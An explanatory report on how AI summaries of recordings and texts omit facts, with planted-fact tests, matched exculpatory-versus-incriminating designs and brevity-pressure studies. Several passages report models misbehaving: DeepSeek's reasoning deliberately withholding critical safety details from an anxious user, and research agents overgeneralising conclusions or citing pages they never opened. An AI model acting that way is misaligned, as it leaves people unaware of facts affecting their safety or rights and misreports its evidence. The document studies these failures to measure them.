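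### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript usually loses intonation, emphasis, pauses and background noise. If the cashier in the shop asks "He paid?" and the software leaves out the question mark, the question becomes a statement. The door alarm probably won't appear in the transcript. Transcription errors can remove spoken facts too, and speech recognition makes more errors with some speakers than with others.

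*Summarizing Speech* describes research by Sharma and colleagues in which people who heard the recordings wrote more selective and more factually consistent summaries than people who read transcripts.

How much an AI system gains from processing audio directly, rather than working from a transcript, depends on the kind of fact. In *Spoken DialogSum*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches on conversations with synthetic speech. For factual summaries, a system that transcribed the speech and gave the text to a language model scored 22.0 on ROUGE-L, about the same as the best audio-based model at 21.5. For summaries of the speakers' emotions, the transcript-based system scored 21.6 and the best audio-based model scored 30.8.

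Four of the other five sound-based models did worse than the transcript-based system on emotions, so receiving the sound doesn't guarantee a better result. The evidence is limited because the models were older and ROUGE measures only shared words. A language model also assigned the emotions by reading the scripts, so the test doesn't include cases in which someone's voice contradicts their words.

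### Sounds that models receive but don't report

Models that receive sound directly still report speech much more reliably than other sounds. *AVSCap* measures this with 1,226 clips that people described in detail. Gemini 3 Pro's captions conveyed 80% of the speech events but 40% of the music and 28% of the sound effects. Captions from Qwen2.5-Omni, a smaller model with freely available weights, conveyed 14% of the speech events, 4% of the music and 7% of the sound effects.

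The scoring rules may exaggerate the difference. A caption had to mention the sound itself, so one that reported "an explosion" without calling it loud could count as missing the sound, although most readers would infer it.

The researchers also examined the missed events in 200 cases. Weaker models often left sounds out, while stronger ones more often mentioned them but got the details wrong or connected them to the wrong event. For a strong model, a sound that doesn't match the fact list may be a fabrication rather than an omission, so the tester has to read the caption to find out which.

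Training explains some of the gap. When the researchers added 10,000 captions of sound effects and music to their own model's training data, its recall rose by about 3.5 percentage points for each but hardly changed for speech.

A model may also detect a sound and then fail to mention it. Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* with 500 clips, half of which had a soundtrack from a different video. They asked Qwen2.5-Omni to describe what it saw and heard. Its descriptions of the sound scored 60% when the soundtrack matched the picture but only 23% when it didn't. In one clip, the picture showed a helicopter while the soundtrack had a crying baby and a child speaking. The model reported the sound of a helicopter and called it "clear and distinct", though it also mentioned a child.

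The researchers then converted the model's internal representations of the sound into words. For the mismatched clips, these words scored 61.4% for capturing the real sounds, even though many of the sounds were missing from the written description. Two other models had similar gaps (75.4% against 22.1%, and 59.9% against 34.1%). When the researchers stopped the text from drawing on the picture in the network's last layers, the descriptions of sound improved greatly, which is good evidence that the picture was suppressing information about the sound.

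The size of the gap is less certain because the written descriptions were penalized for invented sounds, while the internal words were scored only for the real sounds they included. The study also covers only models with freely available weights and mainly sounds other than speech. Mismatched soundtracks are rarer in real life, though an off-screen alarm creates a similar conflict between sound and picture.

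So a wrong answer to "What do you hear?" doesn't prove that the model failed to detect the sound. To check, a tester can remove the picture and ask again. If the model then reports the alarm, the picture was probably interfering. Telling the model to ignore the picture is less reliable. In an *AVSCap* test, Gemini 3.1 Pro included visual information in 48% of descriptions that were supposed to cover only sound, and in 11% even when the instructions explicitly ruled it out.

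### Position in the input

Whether a model conveys a fact may also depend on where the fact comes in the input. Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) tested this in *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs*, using nine models and 708 videos, each up to two minutes long. They gave the models two or four videos at once, asked for a separate summary of each, and rotated the order until every video had been in every position. Because the videos stayed the same, a consistent difference in recall between positions would be due to the order.

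Their first measure, directional positional bias (DPB), shows whether a model favours earlier or later videos. If C₁ to C₄ are the recall scores for the four positions,

DPB = (−C₁ − C₂/3 + C₃/3 + C₄) ÷ (C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + C₄).

A negative result means that earlier videos did better. But a model could neglect the two middle videos and still have a DPB of zero, so the second measure, the middle-edge gap (MEG), compares them with the first and last:

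MEG = (C₂ + C₃)/2 − (C₁ + C₄)/2.

On one set of short household videos, for example, Qwen3-VL-8B had recall of 43.9%, 41.2%, 40.5% and 42.9% for the four positions. Its DPB was close to zero, at −0.4%, but its MEG was −2.6 percentage points.

The results show no general preference for the beginning or the end. With pairs of short household videos, GPT-5.4 had a DPB of −15%, meaning its recall was roughly a third higher for the first video than for the second. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite bias, at +18%. With four such videos, both models had a DPB of about +2%.

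Weakness in the middle was more common. MEG was negative in 38 of the 54 combinations of model and video type, but never by more than 5 points. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, it was negative in only five of their 12 combinations. Each combination used only 27 groups of videos, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the middle videos did worse because the summaries were too short. For one set of longer household videos, they requested two, four or six sentences per video. The MEG was −2.3 points with two sentences, −2.5 with four and −4.2 with six. Among summaries that had exactly the requested number of sentences, it was −0.6, −2.6 and −3.7. Longer summaries evidently helped the first and last videos more than the middle ones. In four of the six sets of videos, the middle positions gained less than the outer ones.

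This matters for the third diagnostic check because the model may have perceived a fact but still left it out of a longer summary, using the extra space for something else. It is also a reason not to blame every uneven loss on brevity, although very short summaries may hide a bias by omitting most details from every position.

Telling models to pay equal attention to each video didn't reliably help. Xu and colleagues tried asking one model for one summary at a time, with all the videos still in the input. This raised recall in the weakest position by 2.9 points with four videos but lowered it by 4.1 points with two.

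These experiments compare whole videos. Moving an event within a single recording is harder because it can change the story, as it would if the payment came after the accusation instead of before it. A tester can instead move unrelated material, such as ten minutes of ordinary customers, from the start to the end. The payment and accusation then come earlier but stay in the same order.

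## Planting a fact to test whether it survives

Planting a fact avoids the risk that whoever listed a recording's facts overlooked or misunderstood something. If a tester adds a five-second scene of someone making a payment, she knows exactly what happened, when, and whether it could be seen or heard. She can also make two versions of the recording that differ only in the planted fact, so any consistent difference between their summaries must be due to that fact.

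Many long-video tests plant an item in the video, but most then ask the model about it directly. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a test that inserted one important frame into a long video and asked a question that depended on it. The model answered correctly every time for videos of up to 30 minutes, and 99.5% of the time for videos of about two hours. But a model that can find a frame when asked about it may still leave it out of a summary.

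*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) measured how often models omit a finding under a narrow request that they report when asked openly. It used 64 short radiology texts, each describing a lung nodule and a more dangerous finding, such as air trapped around a lung. When asked for all significant findings, four models reported the dangerous one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported it in 8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%. In a smaller test of newer models, GPT-5 never mentioned it under the narrower instruction, while Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in at least 83% of cases. The study used written texts and narrow requests, not summaries of recordings, but its method is still useful because it counted a fact as suppressed only if the same model had reported it from the same input when asked openly.

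### NOAH

In *NOAH*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether video captions include a planted clip. They began with 1,000 videos that each had at least four separate events. For each video, they ranked clips from other videos by similarity using CLIP, a model that turns images into numbers so that software can compare their content. They then made nine versions of each video by inserting one of three clips (the most similar, the least similar or one from the middle of the ranking) at the start, middle or end. The resulting 9,000 videos average 199 seconds.

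GPT-4o compared each caption with a list of the events in the video. The main measures are the average share of original events that a caption omits and the average share of inserted events that it omits. The scoring was lenient, since an event with several actions counted as present if the caption mentioned any of them. An event that a caption described wrongly counted as a fabrication, not an omission.

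| Model | Captions omitting at least one event | Original events omitted | Inserted events omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.8% | 15.3% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 26.3% | 40.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 93.5% | 39.3% | 34.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 97.9% | 48.3% | 43.8% |
| Video-LLaVA | 99.9% | 78.2% | 85.9% |

Newer models have since replaced all five. The rates also depend on the judge. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the same captions, the rates fell to 9.3% of original events and 11.1% of inserted ones for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and to 19.2% and 32.5% for GPT-4o. The two judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the rates.

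Sparse frame sampling doesn't explain the commercial models' omissions. The models received 128 evenly spaced frames, and every inserted clip made up at least a ninth of the finished video, so about 14 or more of those frames showed the clip.

### Whether models drop events that don't fit the story

Lee and colleagues attribute many of these errors to a "narrative prior", a tendency to prefer a coherent story over what the video shows. In one of their examples, a model's account of a vacuum cleaner commercial left out a shot of a noise meter. If they are right, a summary of the shop recording might omit the payment because it doesn't fit a story about theft.

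The omission rates alone don't support this explanation. Four of the 15 models, including Qwen2.5-VL-72B and LLaVA-OneVision, omitted inserted events less often than original ones. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison in which three models captioned the original video, the inserted clip and the combined video separately.

| Model | Inserted event omitted: clip alone | Inserted event omitted: combined video | Original events omitted: original video | Original events omitted: combined video |
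|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 80.8% | 90.7% | 76.4% | 79.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 68.4% | 83.0% | 69.9% | 67.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 56.0% | 58.4% | 52.2% | 46.9% |

All three models omitted the inserted event more often in the combined video than when the clip was shown alone. However, they received eight frames of the clip when it was shown alone and only one in the combined video, so even a model with no bias toward coherent stories would probably omit the event more often. The caption of the combined video also had to cover several other events.

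The comparison for original events is fairer because the models received the same eight frames of the original video both times. Two of the three models omitted fewer original events after the insertion. Lee and colleagues suggest that a narrative prior may sometimes reinforce a model's understanding of the original video. But if the hypothesis can explain both a rise and a fall in omissions, neither result tests it well.

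Under the hypothesis, models should also omit the clips least similar to their surroundings most often. LLaVA-OneVision instead omitted similar clips more often, possibly because a caption can easily merge a clip with surroundings that look like it. For Video-LLaVA, a clip's position mattered more than its similarity. The comparison used different clips for the similar and dissimilar cases, so some may also have been harder to describe wherever they appeared.

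Giving the models more frames had mixed results. As the number of frames rose from eight to 64, mPLUG-Owl3's omission rate for inserted events fell from 57% to 34%, which suggests that eight frames had given it too little evidence. LLaVA-NeXT-Video's rate stayed at about 75%, which Lee and colleagues interpret as persistent suppression. But the eight-frame figures published for LLaVA-NeXT-Video are identical to those from the more lenient judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash. With GPT-4o as the judge, the eight-frame rate was 82.5%. If GPT-4o also judged the captions made with more frames, the rate fell to between 73% and 76%.

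NOAH shows that models often omit a distinct event that takes up a sizeable part of a video. It's plausible that they omit it because it doesn't fit, but NOAH doesn't show this. A better test would give the model the same frames of the clip in both conditions. It would also insert the same clip into one video where it fits and another where it doesn't.

*When Does Temporal Grounding Help Video Reasoning?* (2026) describes a question-answering test that already has some of the necessary safeguards. Every inserted clip received at least three frames. Two people also checked 1,000 candidate questions and rejected 275, including 32 that a model could have answered without the clip and 46 whose clip shared content with the surrounding video.

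### A matched test for slanted omission

An exculpatory fact planted in a recording of an accusation contradicts the accusation, while a clip from an unrelated video is out of place but usually contradicts nothing. A system's omissions are slanted if it loses facts that favour one side more often than comparable facts that favour the other. The direction of the slant matters in criminal cases because, as *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) points out, an omission can weaken a strong case or strengthen a weak one.

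Slant is hard to measure with facts already in the material. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had models summarise 200 Swiss court judgments from the viewpoint of a judge, a prosecutor or another lawyer. They scored each summary by taking the share of favourable facts it included and subtracting the share of unfavourable ones. The summaries tended to favour the assigned role, even when the instructions asked for balance. This score is a useful measure of how one-sided a summary is, but the favourable facts in a judgment may also be longer, more prominent or more central to the case, so a difference doesn't show that a model included them because they were favourable.

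Zou and Xu (2026) give an example of the same difficulty in *WORTH Benchmark*. They asked models to pick the key clues in a detective story that had a sentence casting suspicion on someone next to one that pointed to innocence. In 37 runs, the models picked the sentence casting suspicion 25 times and never picked the other. The test used only one pair of sentences, which weren't matched for prominence, and detective writers deliberately play down important evidence.

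A tester can match exculpatory and incriminating facts by making two versions of each recording and planting one kind of fact in each. In the shop recording, the cashier might say "I saw him pay for it" in one version and "I saw him slip it away" in the other. The speaker, moment, loudness and length stay the same. If the fact is shown rather than spoken, the man could spend five seconds handing over a card in one version and five seconds hiding a second item in the other, at the same distance from the camera and in the same number of sampled frames.

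The rules Karkehabadi and colleagues set for altering facts in transcripts also work here. The replacement has to change the meaning, keep the same type of information and similar wording, and remain plausible. Their results shifted when they only reworded a fact, so the tester should use several wordings for each kind of fact.

Even in a well-matched pair, one fact can fit the rest of the recording better than the other. After an accusation of theft, the incriminating statement fits the story and the exculpatory one doesn't. A tester could separate the effect of fit from the effect of whether a fact incriminates or exculpates by making half of the recordings suggest innocence, for instance by having the manager greet the man as an honest regular customer. If the system still omits exculpatory facts more often in those recordings, the more likely cause is that those facts are exculpatory.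 If it now omits incriminating facts more often, poor fit is the better explanation.

The tester also needs a version with neither fact, to find out how often the judge model marks each one as present when it isn't. For example, the judge might mark the cashier's incriminating statement as present in a summary that mentions only the guard's accusation. Shin included a similar control in a test with stars and discs added to chest images. When GPT-4o was asked to describe everything in images without an added object, it reported one 36% of the time.

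The scoring method can itself be biased. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, made male and female versions of 617 care records and had models summarise both. Before scoring the summaries, Rickman tested three tone-rating tools on the records themselves and excluded one because it gave different scores to records that differed only in gender. Using the remaining measures, Rickman found no gender differences in Llama 3's summaries, but Gemma's focused more on health problems when the person was a man. The equivalent check in a test of slanted omission is to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each kind of fact.

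### Counting the pairs

Suppose a tester makes both versions of 200 recordings, has a system summarise all 400, and gets these results:

| | Exculpatory fact kept | Exculpatory fact lost |
|---|---|---|
| Incriminating fact kept | 150 | 30 |
| Incriminating fact lost | 10 | 10 |

The incriminating fact survived in 180 of 200 summaries (90%) and the exculpatory fact in 160 (80%). Evidence about which kind the system loses more often comes only from the 40 recordings where one fact survived and the other didn't. Both survived in 150 of the rest, and neither did in ten. If the kind of fact made no difference, either fact would be equally likely to be the one missing from each of the 40 summaries.

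McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even. If b is the number of recordings where only the incriminating fact survived and c the number where only the exculpatory fact did,

McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c).

The test statistic here is (30 − 10)² ÷ 40 = 10. By chance alone, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in about 5% of tests, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur in about one test in 450. The ten-point difference in survival has a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 16 points.

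A report of such a test should give all four counts. Survival rates of 90% and 80% could also come from 20 recordings where only the incriminating fact survived and none where only the exculpatory fact did. The statistic would then be 20 instead of 10.

When few pairs differ, the exact coin-toss probability is better than the formula. In one of Shin's comparisons, only nine pairs of answers from GPT-5 were usable. In all nine, GPT-5 included the dangerous finding under the open instruction and omitted it under the narrow one. If the instruction made no difference, the chance of all nine pairs going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁹, or about 0.4%, so even this small sample was informative.

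Good systems are harder to test because they lose few facts of either kind. Suppose a system lost 4% of exculpatory facts and 2% of incriminating ones, never both in the same recording. With 200 recordings, the split would be 8 to 4 and the statistic only 1.3. Raising the statistic to 4 would take about 600 recordings. Summarising the same 200 recordings three times would not be a substitute, because the test assumes that the pairs are independent.

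### Related tests on recordings

No published study appears to have run this matched test of exculpatory and incriminating facts on recordings. In the closest paired comparison, Menz and colleagues processed the same 100 pharmacist interviews with and without the picture and compared the results using McNemar's test, but they did not vary whom a fact favoured. They also treated entries from the same interview as independent pairs, though the difference in omissions was so large that this is unlikely to have changed the conclusion.

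*MedVoiceBias* (2025) describes a controlled test of how a speaker's age, gender and vocal expression affect the clinical decisions of models that process sound. The test doesn't show whether a summary would leave out what some speakers said.

In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) planted 20 interpreter mistakes, nine of them omissions, in recordings of five scripted medical consultations in Spanish and English. One commercial note-writing system carried six of the nine omissions into its notes, and another carried seven. In one case, the interpreter left out the patient's statement in Spanish that they didn't hear well. One system then wrote that the patient had "no other hearing problems", turning the omission into a fabrication.

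The systems could sometimes recover a missing fact from the original Spanish, as one did with a child's wheezing. But Rabotin and colleagues do not report a version of the recordings in which the interpreter made no mistakes, so it is unclear how many of the missing facts the systems would have left out anyway.

Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, say they know of no earlier published test of models that analyse the picture in police body-camera footage.

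### When no planted fact is lost

A test in which every planted fact survives doesn't prove that the system never loses one. If the true loss rate is p, the probability of seeing no losses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest loss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, a formula set out in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*:

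upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 trials with no losses, the limit is 0.99%. A system that loses one fact in a hundred could therefore pass the test and still lose about 1,000 such facts in 100,000 summaries. With only 20 trials, the limit is 14%. For more than about 30 trials, the limit is approximately 3 ÷ n. *Missing data as data* credits this approximation, called the rule of three, to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

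*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of medical treatments, recommends also asking how thorough the search for harm was. Here, that means asking how reliably the judge recognises lost facts. If it recognises only 70% of them, 300 trials without a recorded loss count as only about 210, and the limit rises to 1.4%. The limit also applies only to the kind of fact tested, so planting the same spoken sentence in 300 recordings reveals little about how often summaries omit silent events.

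### Artificial insertions

A model may handle a planted fact differently from a real one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their combined videos look less natural than ordinary footage, although advertisements and television series also change scene abruptly. A model might mention a planted clip because it stands out, or leave it out because it looks like an editing mistake or an unrelated advertisement.

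*NeMo* (2025) criticises an earlier benchmark for inserting still pictures of fruit into unrelated videos. Its own test uses clips from the same source, with similar people, backgrounds and camera work. This makes the planted clip less conspicuous, but it can be harder to tell whether a caption refers to that clip or to a similar moment elsewhere.

Some evidence suggests that artificial material can give realistic results. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) reports that replacing synthetic voices with human recordings left the pattern of results much the same, with a rank correlation above 0.9 for every model. However, that test measured how models judge replies to emotional speech, and a high rank correlation doesn't guarantee equal error rates. Shin also tested real chest X-rays with nothing added. In one example, a model reported an enlarged heart when asked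 an open question but omitted it when asked to count ribs. The judges disagreed about the real findings too often for Shin to measure the size of the effect.

A matched test reduces the problem because both versions contain a planted fact. If the edits are equally noticeable, they should affect both survival rates in much the same way, so the difference between the rates is more trustworthy than either rate alone. Comparing an edited recording with an untouched one lacks this advantage. The tester can avoid a visible or audible join in a staged scene, like the one in the shop, by filming it twice and having the actors change only the planted line or action. The performances will still differ slightly, so the tester should film several takes of each version.

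## Whether pressure to be brief removes inconvenient facts

A matched test with planted facts can show that a system loses one kind of fact more often than another, but not why. One suspected cause is pressure to be brief. Short summaries may keep the main message but lose the facts that complicate it, such as warnings, exceptions, doubts and contrary evidence.

The suspicion that pressure to be brief removes inconvenient facts combines three claims that need different evidence. The first, that shorter texts contain fewer facts, is trivially true. The second is that brevity removes some kinds of fact more than others. The third is that training a model to be brief, rather than just asking it to be, makes it leave out inconvenient facts even when it has room for them.

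Every good summariser drops trivia first. Selection becomes a problem when inconvenient facts are dropped more often than other equally important facts. This could happen without any bias against them, because a qualification depends on the statement it qualifies. In the shop recording, "A guard accused a man of stealing an item" makes sense without the payment, while "He had already paid for it" makes little sense without the accusation. If a summary has room for only one of them, it is more likely to include the accusation. But space is rarely that tight, and both facts fit in nine words: "Guard accused man of stealing item he'd already bought."

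### The length ladder

Having a model summarise the same source at several lengths can show what it drops first. Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, did this with limits of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. They tested 13 models on abstracts of clinical trials, sections of research papers, and meeting transcripts averaging about 10,800 words.

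For each type of text, GPT-4o proposed questions that most such texts answer, such as which condition a trial treated. Another model answered each question from the full text and split the answer into separate claims. Software then checked which of those claims each summary conveyed:

answerability = claims in the full answer that the summary conveys ÷ all claims in the full answer.

A question has high salience for the model if it can still be answered from the shortest summaries. For the clinical trial abstracts, questions about the study's focus and the condition being treated scored well even with 10-word summaries. The study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. Only 26% of the abstracts mentioned adverse effects, but summaries of those abstracts included them fairly consistently, which is some evidence against a general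 tendency to drop bad news.

Eighteen experts also rated how important each question was for a summary. The table gives examples from the scientific texts, with answerability rescaled to the experts' 1-to-5 scale.

| Question | Answerability in summaries | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| What was the main outcome? | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| What does the study imply or recommend? | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| How did the treated group compare with the control group? | 3.2 | 5.0 |
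| Which statistical results were significant? | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| What limitations does the study note? | 1.1 | 2.3 |

The models kept recommendations that physicians thought a summary could do without, and often left out the comparisons a reader would need to judge them. This fits the suspicion that summaries keep conclusions and drop the evidence behind them. The models also dropped almost all limitations, the most obviously inconvenient item in the table, but the physicians gave those a low rating too.

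Across all the texts, the models' priorities matched the experts' only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.24. The average for meetings was still only 0.31, but four models reached 0.51 to 0.59 on them, close to the experts' agreement with one another (0.60).

Each model's priorities were stable, with a correlation of 0.98 between repeated runs. Models from the same developer didn't consistently agree more with each other than with other developers' models. Rerunning a summary or switching to another system may therefore not recover a kind of fact that the first summary left out.

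The ladder alone can't show that a model drops facts because they are inconvenient. A statistical result takes more words to state than the name of a disease, so it may drop out first because of its length. A stronger test would apply the ladder to matched facts, such as the cashier's exculpatory and incriminating statements, and find the shortest summary that includes each one.

### Arguments that survive a word limit

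*Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026) used word limits in a similar way on 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. Eight models answered each question five times at each word limit (50, 100, 150, 200 and 1,000 words) and five times with no limit. A judge model compared the answers with 243 arguments written by a professional debater, up to seven for each side of a question.

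Every model included fewer of the listed arguments as the word limit fell. Only 13 to 22% of the arguments appeared in at least half of a model's answers at every limit from 50 to 200 words, while 26 to 35% never appeared at those limits. Even with a limit of 1,000 words, no model covered more than 58.4% of the arguments, so lack of space wasn't the only reason for the omissions.

Under the short limits, all eight models prioritized socially libertarian arguments over authoritarian ones, and economically left-wing arguments over right-wing ones. This is good evidence that models don't drop arguments at random when space is short. Brevity didn't create the preference, because the models also gave libertarian and left-wing arguments more of the space in answers with limits of 150 words or more. It is unclear whether brevity strengthened the preference, because the researchers measured it differently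 in short and long answers.

Models given the same word limit also wrote summaries of different lengths. With a limit of 200 words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 190 words and Grok 4 averaged 107. A tester who uses the length ladder should therefore compare summaries by their actual length.

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan cite *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026), a study of how such preferences change during training. Peter and colleagues compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with post-trained versions of the same models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and give better answers. They asked models from eight families for the best solution to climate change, usually in one sentence, and ran each of 64 wordings of the question 50 times.

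Renewable energy became much more prominent after post-training. The odds that a large post-trained model would mention it were about 45 times those for a smaller base model. Social and political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy became less prominent. In a second test, on poverty and homelessness, post-training reduced mentions of landlord reform but increased mentions of universal basic income, so post-training doesn't simply remove radical proposals.

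These results show that training can change which topics a model selects for a short answer, but not that a reward for brevity caused the change, because post-training combines several kinds of training. Peter and colleagues also note that the post-trained models tended to be more concise. In one of their examples, the base model's sentence has 66 words and the post-trained model's has 25. Some topics may therefore have disappeared just because the answers were shorter.

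### A saved preference for short answers

Cahyono tested the effect of a user's preference for brevity more directly. Five AI assistants answered questions about 100 everyday decisions in areas such as health, money, law and safety. Each assistant's memory contained facts that created a risk, such as the user having an attached garage. In one condition, it also contained the line "Prefers short, simple answers."

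Each model answered every question twice with the preference and twice without it. Two judge models checked the answers, and a critical item counted as missing only if both marked it absent.

| Model | Answers missing a critical item, no preference | Answers missing a critical item, saved preference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
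| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

Depending on the model, 78 to 96% of the omissions under the preference were silent. These shares are less certain than the miss rates because the judges often disagreed about whether an answer signalled a gap (kappa was 0.25). To be cautious, Cahyono counted an omission as silent only when neither judge saw a signal.

One of the questions was where to put a petrol generator to keep it out of the rain. Without the preference for brevity, Gemini wrote 333 words and warned against running it in a garage. With the preference, it wrote only 23 words but still gave safety advice, telling the user to keep the generator at least 20 feet from the house, garage, windows and doors. The short answer didn't mention carbon monoxide, the reason for the distance, and the judges disagreed about whether it conveyed the warning against indoor use.

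The preference cut Gemini's median answer from 482 words to 38, so Cahyono also estimated the effect at equal length. This analysis combined the short-answer preference with other memories, such as one describing the user as anxious. Across the five models, these memories raised the share of answers missing a critical item by 14 percentage points, but by only 3 points at equal length (95% confidence interval 1 to 6). The equal-length increase was 10 points for Gemini and 6 for DeepSeek, with no clear effect for the other three.

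Most of the loss thus accompanied shorter answers, but Gemini and DeepSeek also seem to have included different content. The estimate for Gemini is uncertain because the median length of its answers in this analysis was 478 words without such memories and 84 with them, so there were probably few answers of similar length to compare.

All five models cut optional items more heavily than critical ones, which protected critical information to some extent. With these memories, the share of critical items that Gemini's answers conveyed fell from 88% to 70%, while the share of optional items fell from 45% to 23%.

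Some of the omissions were deliberate. When the memory described a user who was anxious and preferred short answers, DeepSeek's written reasoning included a decision to leave something out for that user 61% of the time. The reasoning usually referred to "numbers", "details" or "scary details" without naming the critical item. This is close to dropping facts because they are unwelcome, although describing the user as anxious encouraged it.

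The assistants were answering questions, not summarising recordings, so they had to supply the warnings from general knowledge. A summariser has the facts in its input, which could make it less likely to leave out a critical one, but a long recording also has far more facts to fit into the same space.

### Two ways to keep critical facts in a short text

Cahyono tried two remedies under stronger pressure. The memory described the user as anxious and preferring short answers, and the question ended with a request to keep the answer simple.

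The first remedy was an instruction to keep anything that might change the user's decision or affect their safety, finances or legal situation, however simple the answer. The model also had to say in one line if it had left out details. The second remedy split the work into two steps. The model first listed one to three points the user had to know, without seeing the description of the user's preferences and anxiety. It then wrote a simple answer that had to include those points. The table shows the share of answers that missed a critical item.

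| Model | No remedy | Instruction | Must-know points first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 58% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47% | 31% | 19% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 37% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 26% | 26% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23% | 13% | 10% |

The instruction mainly made the models flag that something was missing. It reduced silent omissions from 18–54% of answers to 2–8%, but most of the missing content was still left out. Listing the points first restored more content than the instruction did in every model except Haiku, where the two remedies restored about the same amount. It also cut silent omissions to 5% or less, partly because the second step required a line saying that more details were available.

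With either remedy, every model still had a higher miss rate than it did without pressure to be brief. Even with the points listed first, the rates were 7 to 28 percentage points higher.

The two-step method would be easy to adapt to recordings. A system could first list the facts the shop manager needs, and only then be given the 50-word limit for the summary. The list can include only facts the system has detected, though, so this wouldn't recover a payment missing from the transcript.

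### Qualifiers lost from summaries of research

Scientific findings usually hold only for particular people, a particular period and a particular comparison. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested whether summaries keep such limits by comparing 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts or articles. A conclusion counted as generalised if it described a whole category instead of a specific group or quantity, used the present tense for a past result, or recommended an action.

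In one study, the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in such patients. Its conclusion left out the period, the comparison with a placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index. These omissions produced a broader claim that is a fabrication.

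Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI and expert summaries of 100 medical articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds ratios can sound more dramatic than the difference in shares, since if 20% of the expert summaries had contained a generalised conclusion, for instance, about 55% of the AI summaries would have.

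Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.90 compared with a plain request. The table shows what share of the summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained such a conclusion; 20% of the abstracts themselves did.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
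| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

The three Claude models in the study were exceptions. None generalised significantly more than the original abstracts, so language models don't inevitably lose qualifiers when they summarise.

The measure counts some harmless changes, such as a switch from saying that coffee "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats to saying that it "does not significantly increase" them. Few readers would treat those statements differently. The figures therefore measure how often models broadened the wording of a conclusion, not how often they would have changed a reader's decision.

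Two findings also cast doubt on brevity as the main cause. The experts had to shorten the same articles, but their summaries didn't generalise significantly more than the originals. Asking the models for accuracy made them overgeneralise more, even though it didn't call for shorter summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that people who rate answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable statements to cautious and precise ones, but they didn't test this explanation.

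Newer systems also lose qualifiers in long texts. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined reports that seven AI systems had written from many sources. It defines smoothing as making a conclusion stronger or broader than the cited evidence warrants. One report, for example, favoured a newer way of generating images over an established one. A paper it cited found that people preferred the newer model's images, but that the model scored lower than its rival on a standard test.

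After other models searched the sources for evidence on both sides, a judge model rated each main conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. For every system and set of questions, at least 22% of conclusions scored 3 or more. Google's Gemini Deep Research did worst, with 85 to 93%, although it wrote the longest reports. Within each system, longer reports had slightly more smoothing, if anything, with a weak average correlation of 0.12.

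This is fairly strong evidence that lack of space isn't the only cause. Compression may still play a role, since even a long report may reduce dozens of sources to a few conclusions. Another cause may be that the systems didn't read enough. The version of GPT-5.6 Luna with web search opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

### What training rewards

Developers can train a model to write at a chosen length by including length in the reward, the score that the training tries to increase. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) gives an example for summaries:

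length reward = exp(−|actual length − target length| ÷ target length).

The reward is 1 at the target length, 0.61 at half that length and 0.37 at twice that length, so it discourages summaries that are too short as well as too long. The developers added it because models often ignore length limits in their instructions. In early trials, some summaries were up to five times the target length.

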